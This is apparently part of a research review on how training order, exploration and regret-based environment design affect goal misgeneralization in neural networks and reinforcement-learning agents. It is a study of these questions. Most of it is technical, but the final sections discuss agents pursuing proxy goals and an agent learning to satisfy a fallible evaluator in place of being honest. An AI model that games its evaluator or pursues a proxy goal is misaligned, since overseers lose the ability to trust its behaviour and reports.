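Animals have critical periods, early stretches of life in which a temporary sensory problem can do permanent harm. For example, a kitten that can't use one eye in its first months may never see normally with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a network learning to recognise small photographs. They first trained it on photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, then switched to sharp ones. However long the blurred phase lasted, they trained the network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the data).

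If the training photographs stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error rate was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp photographs. A period of blur late in training did little or no harm.

The type of fault also mattered. Turning the photographs upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise but learns from blurred ones that photographs contain no fine detail. If so, the harm comes from what the network learned in the first phase as well as from the time it lost.

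Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found that resetting the learning rate at the switch to sharp photographs almost closed the gap. The rate in this setup falls by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred photographs it is about a twentieth of its starting value. Without a reset, the network has to learn from the sharp photographs in very small steps. The falling rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate. Still, the damage is much less permanent than the comparison with kittens suggests.

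### Starting with part of the data

Developers often receive new data after they have trained a network. They can save time with a "warm start", continuing from the trained network instead of starting again with random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that this can make the network less accurate. They trained an 18-layer network on half of a set of photographs until it stopped improving, then on the whole set. It fitted the training photographs as well as a network trained on the whole set from scratch. On new photographs, however, it scored 51.7% with one training algorithm and 74.4% with another, while the network trained from scratch scored 56.2% and 78.0%.

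Even a few epochs of training on the first half of the data hurt generalization somewhat. But a warm start made no significant difference to logistic regression, as expected for a simpler method with a convex loss.

Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap, but with these settings the warm-started networks took as long to train as new ones. Their final weights were also very different from those at the end of the first phase, so the networks had apparently lost most of what they had learned in it. A better remedy, called "shrink and perturb", was to shrink all the weights toward zero and add a little random noise before the second phase. This closed the gap and still saved some training time.

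These experiments don't show whether the narrow first phase or the extra training caused the problem. Lee and colleagues separated the two by giving every network the same number of updates. Some networks began with 1,000 passes through a tenth of the data, while others began with 100 passes through all of it. All then trained on the full set for another 100 passes. The smaller the first set, the lower the final accuracy on new examples, so the harm came from the narrow first phase rather than the extra training.

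The warm-started networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they had lost generalizability but not trainability. Several methods for preserving trainability did not change accuracy on new examples. Shrink and perturb improved it, as did training on altered copies of the pictures.

Pawlak found that starting with only 2% of the photographs did more harm than starting with heavily corrupted versions of all of them, but resetting the learning rate closed this gap completely. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer an explanation based on the size of each update relative to the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, so an update of the same size changes the network less and less. When Lyle and colleagues stopped the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, networks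 that had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of the data ended up equally accurate. Later training therefore seems able to reverse the effects of a narrow start if the updates are large enough.

### Agents that overfit their first experiences

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, and many agents store this data and train on it repeatedly. Because the earliest data is available for longest, it can have too much influence on what the agent learns. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

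An ordinary agent made one update for each new data point, so it made far more than 100,000 updates over the same period and still learned to run. The harm therefore came from making so many updates on so little data, not from the number of updates alone.

Early training can leave an agent's network unable to learn from good data. Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored data to a new agent. The new agent learned quickly, so the old one was not failing because poor early learning had made it collect useless data.

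Their remedy was to reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the stored data. This raised a summary score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48, and the score on a set of simulated robot tasks from 501 to 656. Lyle and colleagues instead tried raising the learning rate at intervals, which helped in some games but made training unstable in others. It worked more reliably when they did it only early in training.

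These experiments show that a narrow start can reduce learners' ability on the kind of task they trained on. None of them tested how learners behave in unfamiliar situations.

### When one clue hides another

Gradient starvation, which can be used to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, occurs when a network learns one useful feature so well that it has little left to learn from and never properly learns a second.

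A small example shows how this works. Suppose a program sorts pictures into two classes, and both color and shape reveal the right class. Color is the stronger signal, by a factor of three. With weights a for color and b for shape, the score for the right answer is

s = 3a + b.

The program gives the wrong answer a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + eˢ).

Both weights start at zero, so the error p starts at 50%. With the usual loss for this kind of problem, each training step raises a by 3ηp and b by ηp, where η is the learning rate, so both steps shrink as p falls. Once the program has learned from color alone to bring p down to 1%, the weight for shape grows 50 times more slowly than it would have at the start, even though shape is just as informative.

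The table compares three training orders. In the last two, the program first trains on pictures with only one of the clues until p is 1%. All three end with training on pictures with both clues until p is 0.5%.

| Training | Score from color (3a) | Score from shape (b) | Probability of the right answer when color misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues throughout | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Color only, then both | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
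| Shape only, then both | 0.6 | 4.7 | 98% |

All three programs give the right answer a probability of 99.5% on familiar pictures. On pictures where color points to the wrong class, two of them are confidently wrong and the third is nearly always right. Mastering one clue first can therefore determine what a learner does when clues conflict, which can be good or bad depending on the clue. Teaching shape first would also be slow, because reaching the same error takes nine times as many steps with shape as with color.

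The example also suggests a remedy, which is to include training pictures with misleading colors. A program that relies on color gets such a picture badly wrong, so p is close to 100% and the signal for learning shape returns to full strength. This may be why a few randomly placed coins helped Langosco and colleagues' agents so much.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the effect more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength.

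They also showed its practical effect by training networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in images colored red or green. Color matched the class in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training led to 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the error from shrinking almost to nothing and so preserves the learning signal. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the maximum of 75% (a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong). However, they chose the penalty's strength using the test images, so it might work less well on an unknown problem.

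This experiment presented both features together, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't test the effect of order. Gradient starvation doesn't seem to explain the harm from warm starts. Lee and colleagues tried the same penalty on warm-started networks, and it didn't improve the networks' accuracy on new examples.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

Loss of plasticity can build up over many tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart by making 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures. The tasks were equally difficult on average, but the network's accuracy on new pictures fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a linear network's.

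In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on five classes of pictures, then added five more at a time. The network did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes up to 40 classes, but its accuracy was 5% lower by 100 classes. Many of its units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step eliminated the loss in accuracy.

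These tasks changed suddenly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) inserted intermediate stages between tasks, for example by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task. Networks then kept much more of their plasticity. Liu and Mou argue that a network can get stuck in a poor solution when the task changes suddenly, but can follow a good solution as that solution shifts gradually.

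Loss of plasticity probably has a different cause from critical periods, though it can look like a slower version of one. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that networks with several layers but no nonlinear steps have critical periods, while *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that such networks don't lose plasticity.

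### Long training on broad material

Early training often helps a language model learn something new. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which models that had first learned one language did better at a second. People, by contrast, generally find a second language harder the later they start.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested how long such a benefit lasts. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell. The largest model at first became slightly better at learning Vietnamese, but all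 the models eventually became worse at it. The smallest began to decline after one cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after seven.

Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by about 77%. If this trend continues, a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates far from a fairly small effect, but it roughly agrees with an earlier result. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved versions of a billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% lower afterwards than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

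Springer and colleagues' result may be partly due to forgetting rather than an inability to learn. They found that adding the same amount of random noise to the weights of smaller models did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it may disrupt more of what a heavily trained model has learned.

Springer and colleagues' model was trained on a broad range of text, so a narrow start can't explain its decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. A 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test after 475 billion tokens of this mixture, compared with 320 billion tokens when trained on one language at a time. Long training is therefore enough to reduce plasticity, though narrow stretches may speed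 up the loss.

These problems can arise without early mastery of a narrow task. In image networks, starting with narrow material does harm even when the amount of training is held equal, and the harm begins well before the network has mastered that material. Broad training can cause problems too, but in the language models this took a very large amount of it. The 27-million-parameter model had been trained on more than 17,000 tokens per parameter when it fell below its starting point.

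Developers can reduce the problem during the first phase. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. Models pretrained with more than the usual weight decay of 0.1 learned these tasks better. In the longest runs, 0.1 gave the lowest error at the end of pretraining but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning, so pretraining error alone was not a reliable way to choose between the models.

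## Exploring widely before maximising reward

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a change in its behavior changes what it trains on. At first it tries many different actions. As it gets better at earning reward, it mostly repeats the ones that worked, so its training covers fewer and fewer situations. Exploration, which means trying actions other than those that currently look best, works against this narrowing. An exploration-first curriculum would put exploration at the start of training, but many experiments spread it throughout training or repeat it in every episode (one attempt at the task).

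### A habit that works on one path

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe a problem they call policy confounding. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. An agent that always follows the same policy can make two things occur together even though they have no fixed connection in the environment, and then learn to rely on the coincidence.

Their main example is a small maze with two exits at the far end. A green or purple signal at the start shows which exit to take. The agent gains 1 point for the right exit and loses 1 for the wrong one, and it loses 0.1 for every step. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. With practice, it learns to walk along the upper row after a green signal and the lower row after a purple one. It can then forget the signal, because its position indicates which exit is right.

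The table compares two rules the agent could learn. In the last case, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from one row to the other.

| How the agent reaches the far end | Upper row: green exit; lower row: purple exit | Exit that matches the signal |
|---|---|---|
| By either row at random | Right 50% of the time | Right 100% of the time |
| By its practised route | Right 100% of the time | Right 100% of the time |
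| By its practised route, with ice | Right 0% of the time | Right 100% of the time |

Training can favor going by the signal over going by position only if the agent sometimes leaves its practised route. If it takes the other row in one episode out of ten, going by position earns an average of 0.8 at the exit, while going by the signal earns 1. If it never leaves the route, both rules earn 1.

Suau and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let L be the agent's location. Under the practised policy,

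R(L = green exit) = +1, but R(do(L = green exit)) = ±1.

The "do" means placing the agent at the green exit regardless of how it would normally get there. The reward then depends on the signal, which could have been either color.

The researchers trained agents in the maze without ice, using PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from an agent's recent behavior. The agents' scores on the icy version rose at first, then fell as they settled on their routes. To find out why, the researchers switched the color of the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its choices changed. The switch had a large effect near the end of the upper row after 10,000 steps of training, but no effect there after 100,000. The agent had learned to use the signal where it mattered, and further training on the same task undid that learning.

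The misleading pattern in CoinRun was built into the levels, whereas the agent in the icy maze created its own and could have walked every route during training. Suau and colleagues tested only simple grid worlds, but *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists five other studies with evidence of policy confounding. In one, agents used the game timer and background clouds as cues for what to do next.

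### Early exploration can wear off

Suau and colleagues also tried DQN, an algorithm that stores past experience and keeps training on it. All their DQN agents explored first, starting with completely random actions and reducing the randomness to zero over the first 20,000 steps. Agents that stored their latest 100,000 experiences still did well on the ice long after settling on a route, but those that stored only the latest 10,000 got worse. The smaller store soon contained only the practised routes.

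Agents with the smaller store could still cope with the ice if they kept exploring, taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO agents also kept their performance when random actions replaced 20% of their own throughout training.

Random actions don't always help. In another maze, the agent had to collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. In the test, the agent started next to the door without the key. Extra randomness in training did not teach it to handle this situation, perhaps because occasional random steps rarely take an agent to the door without the key.

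A more deliberate kind of exploration keeps track of what the agent hasn't tried. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with random exploration on a grid of 25 squares. The agent always started in one corner during training and in a different corner in the test, with the goal in the same place. One agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value, Q, and sometimes a random one. The other chose the action with the highest

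Q + c √(log t / N),

where t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has tried that action on that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is largest for neglected actions. It shrinks as the agent tries them but never disappears, so exploration is heaviest early on and continues throughout.

Both agents learned the training route. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new corner. The agents stored a separate value for each square and action, so nothing they learned about one square could carry over to others. The bonus helped because it led the agent to visit more of the grid. This hardly counts as generalization, since the agent could have walked to the test corner during training.

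Jiang and colleagues then tested a neural-network version on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They trained several copies of the network's final layers and measured uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed. Parallel copies of the agent explored uncertain actions to different degrees throughout training. On a range of levels that included new ones, the median score was almost three times that of a similar algorithm without these additions. Removing either the uncertainty measure or the different degrees of exploration lowered the score. Some of the gain may have come from faster learning, which would raise scores on familiar levels too.

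### Exploring at the start of every episode

It is less obvious why exploration should help in places the agent could never have reached during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* with a cross-shaped maze whose goal is in the center. The agent trains on four versions of the maze, each with its own background color and starting arm. For example, if the agent always starts in the top arm of the blue maze, then going down is always correct when the background is blue. There are 16 combinations of color and arm, but an agent that always takes the best route sees only four of them, and in those four the color alone determines the right action.

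PPO agents learned all four versions and then often failed on a white background. Weltevrede and colleagues changed the training so that each episode began with up to eight random steps, which could carry the agent into other arms. The agent then had to reach the goal from there, and it learned only from the steps after the random ones. These agents learned more slowly but did much better on the white background, probably because they had seen each color with several different correct actions.

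The method, Explore-Go, starts every episode with exploration throughout training. In a larger test, agents had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms. They trained on 200 layouts and then faced 200 others with different doorways and goals. Explore-Go improved performance on the new layouts with both DQN and PPO. The comparison counted exploratory steps in each agent's training budget, so extra experience can't explain the gain.

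The ordinary DQN agents in this test also explored heavily at the start. Their rate of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first million of 8 million steps. They stored only the latest 500,000 steps, so by step 1.5 million they had discarded everything from that first million. Explore-Go used the same schedule but added more exploration to every episode, and it did better, so the repeated exploration had a benefit that the initial period did not provide.

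More exploration did not always lead to better generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the continuous exploration Jiang's team had used, but without the uncertainty measure. Agents trained this way visited more of the environment than the Explore-Go agents but did worse on new layouts. DQN estimates a position's value partly from its own estimate for the next position, so an agent that explores without seeing where its best actions would lead can learn wrong values. Explore-Go agents had more accurate values because they tried to solve the task from each place they reached. When the researchers added the exploratory steps to the training data, the values became less accurate and generalization got worse. This supports their explanation, though they acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of visiting more of the environment from the effect of learning accurate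 values.

Explore-Go also helped in a three-dimensional maze based on the game Doom, where the goal could be in four places during training and 14 during testing. With simulated robots, the advantage was clear in one of two tasks when the agents worked from images, but slight and doubtful when they received direct measurements of the robot's position. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place, so the method may help less with other kinds of task.

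### Pretraining on self-set goals

In a real exploration-first order, the agent first learns in environments that give no task reward, then meets tasks that do. Pappalardo (2026) tested this order in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* with a method called ULEE. Its first stage rewards the agent only for reaching goals the system sets for itself.

ULEE uses two policies and a network that predicts difficulty. Training repeats these steps:

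1. A search policy moves around an environment and collects possible goals from the situations it reaches.
2. The difficulty network predicts how often the main policy would fail at each goal after several episodes of practice.
3. The system picks a goal with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main policy tries to reach the goal over several episodes. It isn't told what the goal is, so it has to find out from the reward, using its memory of earlier attempts.
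5. The results update the difficulty network, and the search policy gets reward for finding goals that the network rates as hard.

Other methods choose whole environments by the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return. ULEE's difficulty measure serves a similar purpose, since the agent learns little from goals that are trivial or impossible.

The environments were grids with four or six rooms, containing objects such as keys and balls. Hidden rules could turn one object into another, for example when the agent picked it up. Pappalardo kept 100,000 of a million combinations of goals, rules and objects for evaluation. In all three sets of environments, ULEE agents reached more than twice as many of these new goals within 20 episodes as agents acting at random or pretrained with DIAYN, a method that rewards an agent for developing distinguishable skills. ULEE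 agents also improved with practice, in the best case tripling their average return by the 30th episode. But in two of the three sets, they received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

Pretraining still helped when agents could train for longer on the new tasks. During a billion further steps on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks, ULEE agents kept outperforming agents that started from scratch. Pretraining with DIAYN gave at most a small advantage that soon disappeared.

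These comparisons mix the effect of order with the effect of extra training. ULEE's main policy had 5 billion steps of pretraining and its search policy used another 1.25 billion, while the agents that started from scratch had none. DIAYN agents also had 5 billion steps, so experience alone can't explain ULEE's success, but that comparison varies what the agents practised, not the order. No group trained on the rewarded tasks first and the self-set goals afterwards.

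What the agent practised made a large difference. Pappalardo tried defining a self-set goal as either a target number of each kind of object on the grid or an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. The table gives average returns on some other grid tasks after 20 episodes of adaptation. A return of 1 is close to the maximum.

| Task | Random actions | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact arrangement |
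|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Find a way into a locked room | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The pattern makes sense if unlocking a door changes the number of objects while crossing a room changes only the agent's position. The results varied a lot between the four training runs, especially for the empty room. Still, they suggest that how the designer defines a goal during free exploration determines which skills the agent brings to later tasks.

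### How much pretraining can help in the long run

The benefit of any pretraining has a theoretical limit. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that pretrains on environments drawn from some distribution, then spends K episodes in a new environment from the same distribution. The paper measures the agent's total regret over those K episodes. To allow for the best possible pretraining, it assumes the agent knows the distribution exactly.

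They proved that in some families of environments, even this knowledge reduces regret by at most a constant factor as K grows without limit. The proof gives a factor of 16, and they suspect the true factor could be close to 1. Pretraining supplies a fixed amount of information, while the agent keeps learning from the new environment, so after enough episodes its initial knowledge makes little difference.

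Pretraining can help much more when K is limited. Without it, a typical upper bound on regret grows with

√(S A H K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Ye and colleagues designed a pretraining method that replaces this with

√(C K),

where C is roughly the number of different environments needed to cover nearly all the cases the agent might meet. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 25 steps and 10 likely environments, the second bound is 100 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

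ULEE's tests of 20 or 30 episodes fall in the range where the theory allows large gains, so the two results don't conflict. The theorem also covers pretraining in general, with or without task rewards, and doesn't specifically address exploring first. Ye and colleagues leave open what happens when the new environment comes from a different distribution, the case that matters most for out-of-distribution behavior.

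### Order or coverage?

Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from wider coverage. The DQN agents in the icy maze all explored first, and their later success depended on whether they still trained on that experience or kept exploring. Explore-Go also improved on agents that had already explored at the start. ULEE is the best evidence for exploring before maximising task reward, but its results can't be attributed to the order alone because it also involved additional training.

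Exploring first could cause its own problems, because random behavior is also a policy and can produce misleading patterns. Suau and colleagues suspect that this is partly why Nikishin and colleagues' agents recovered so poorly from heavy training on early random data.

If the effects of early exploration fade, an agent with little stored experience might do better by exploring late. A fair test would give two agents the same number of exploratory steps, early in training for one and late for the other, and then the same final phase of training. None of these studies made that comparison.

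These experiments also provide very little evidence about goals, because they measured return or the number of goals reached. In the cross-shaped maze, the goal was a dark green square in the center in both training and testing, so an agent seeking green squares would get the same score as one seeking the center. Procgen has a similar problem, since it includes CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Nobody checked whether ULEE agents kept pursuing their old self-set goals when these conflicted with a new task.

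The icy maze comes closest to testing goals, because an agent that slips can walk competently to an exit where it loses a point. This behavior is consistent with goal misgeneralization, but also with an agent that still seeks the rewarded exit and has lost track of the signal. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test in which the agent has all the information it needs and two possible goals lead to different actions.

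## Choosing training situations that expose the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal when the situations that would reveal the mistake rarely come up in training. Trainers who know which situations those are can add more of them, and others can have a program search for situations where the agent does much worse than it could. With a search, the training mix changes as the agent learns, because what comes next depends on what the agent currently gets wrong. This makes the order neither mastery-first nor exploration-first.

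### How the search works

Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design, a name that comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The trainer supplies a generator that can produce many versions of an environment, called levels. A second process, the adversary, picks the levels the agent trains on and aims for those with the highest regret. For a policy π in a level θ, regret is

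G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average return and the maximum is over all possible policies π′.

Regret is a better criterion than a low score for choosing training situations. In a maze where walls cut off the reward, every policy scores zero, so regret is also zero. Ranking by regret therefore puts the maze last, while ranking by low score puts it first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also tested an adversary that chose mazes for their low scores. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the ordinary mazes from the generator, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

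Their most advanced method, ACCEL, repeats these steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of random levels. The agent plays them without learning, and the adversary estimates its regret in each.
2. The adversary keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. The agent trains on levels from the store, mainly those ranked highest, and the adversary updates their estimates.
4. The adversary makes 12 small random edits to each of these levels, such as adding or removing a wall. It then estimates the regret in the edited versions and keeps the best of them.

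A simpler method, prioritized level replay (PLR), doesn't edit levels, so it can reuse only those the generator produced. ACCEL seems to do better because it edits levels. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), replacing the edited levels with the same number of new random ones made ACCEL worse than PLR.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate how far the agent falls short of it. One way is to train a second agent on the same levels and use its return as the benchmark. Another is to take the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtract its current average there. A third is to add up how far the agent's results exceed its predictions, on the theory that this means there is more to gain.

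### A mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training in it can never penalise the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a set amount C. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there without ever reaching the cheese.

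Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. The danger is greatest when these levels are rare in training (α close to 0) and common after deployment (β close to 1). Since real training never finds a perfect policy, the theory covers any policy whose return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best.

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises average return on a fixed mix. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

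V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, where

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC.

Nothing in training therefore selects against this policy. The theorem proves only that the policy exists, and whether training produces it depends on the network and the algorithm.

The second theorem is about minimising worst-case regret. If a policy's regret on the worst possible mix of levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every mix Λ,

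V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε.

When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

Suppose one training maze in a hundred is distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. For simplicity, a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for sitting in an empty corner. The table shows a corner-seeking mouse's score as the share of distinguishing mazes changes. A cheese-seeking mouse would always score 1.

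| Share of distinguishing mazes | Corner-seeker's average return | Regret | Within the 2% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the original mix) | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| 100% (the worst case) | 0 | 1 | No |

In a batch of 256 new mazes, two or three would be distinguishing. A corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, so the distinguishing mazes go to the top of the store and the mouse trains on them repeatedly. They only need to make up just over 2% of training for corner-seeking to fall outside the tolerance. Once the mouse starts going to the cheese, its regret in these mazes falls, and the adversary switches to the mazes where its regret is now highest.

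### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games. The first was the corner game. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed.

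The share of the generator's levels that were distinguishing ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with baselines of 0 and 100%. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the keys game, and were tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

When training levels were drawn at random, agents in the corner and keys games pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, the threshold was about 1%. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. The agents that pursued the proxy goal in the first three games still did well in ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had misgeneralized the goal rather than lost skill.

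In the corner game, every regret-based method led to the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving each level. With exact regret, it worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

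The regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agent also had to play levels just to score them, but the extra time doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish game, the researchers extended random training to 1.5 billion steps. This gradually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but when the share was lower, random training still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

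Results in the dish game also depend heavily on what the agent sees. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, even random training was fairly robust with few levels that distinguished the two goals. A proxy that is more prominent in the input is easier to learn, as in gradient starvation, and the theorems don't account for this.

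The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary seldom found any to store. When the generator produced none, the methods could work only if edits created them. ACCEL's standard edits never moved the cheese, but with edits that did, ACCEL worked even in this case. Some agents that did well on average still failed to reach the cheese in particular places.

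The worst failure was in the keys game, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. The estimate relies on the best return the agent has achieved in a level. Suppose a mouse could open three chests but spends so long collecting keys that it has only ever opened one. Its true regret is 2 (ignoring the discount for delay), but its estimated regret is 0, so the adversary discards the level that would have exposed the mistake.

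Other ways of scoring levels could have a similar problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses "learnability", which favors levels the agent solves only some of the time. It is often calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so p is 0 and the maze scores 0, the same as a maze the mouse has mastered. Learnability might still help early in training, when the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think it could reduce goal misgeneralization, but they didn't test this.

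### When the guarantee doesn't hold

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that the trainer knows the proxy goal, but they assume that distinguishing levels are available for training. Such levels are easy to provide in a maze, but much harder to provide for an agent whose proxy goal shows only in situations a simulator can't reproduce. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could in principle choose.

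They also assume that the reward is right in those levels. This may be the more serious limitation, because designers are most likely to misspecify the reward in unusual situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines a related case, in which the reward comes from an evaluator that can make mistakes. An agent trained this way may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest, even if every verdict in training was correct. Searching for high regret wouldn't help, because an agent that always satisfies the evaluator has no regret by the evaluator's standard. In levels where the evaluator is wrong, an honest agent has high regret, so the adversary would train it to stop being honest.

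The second theorem also assumes the agent can see the whole level. If the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and a mouse can open only one, even the best policy fails half the time. Its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5, so a policy that ignores the cheese in half the distinguishing mazes is no worse by this measure. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes how learning then stalls because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further.

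Learning can also stall because of the agent's network. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) used PLR to train agents on simulated physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agents rarely solved, while the agents' weights grew and their internal representations became less varied. Performance improved when the researchers limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learned to predict value, while keeping the same rule for choosing levels. A high regret estimate can therefore mean that the agent has trouble learning, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent has the wrong goal.

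### Does the sequence matter, or only the mix?

An adversary changes both which levels an agent trains on and when. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of levels matters most. Random training worked without any special order once about 10% of levels were distinguishing, so an adaptive sequence isn't necessary. An adversary can reach such a mix even when the distinguishing levels aren't known in advance.

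A direct test would record every level the adversary chose and train a new agent on the same levels in shuffled order. If the new agent also went to the cheese, the order would not have mattered. Neither Abdel Sadek and colleagues nor the later studies below included this test.

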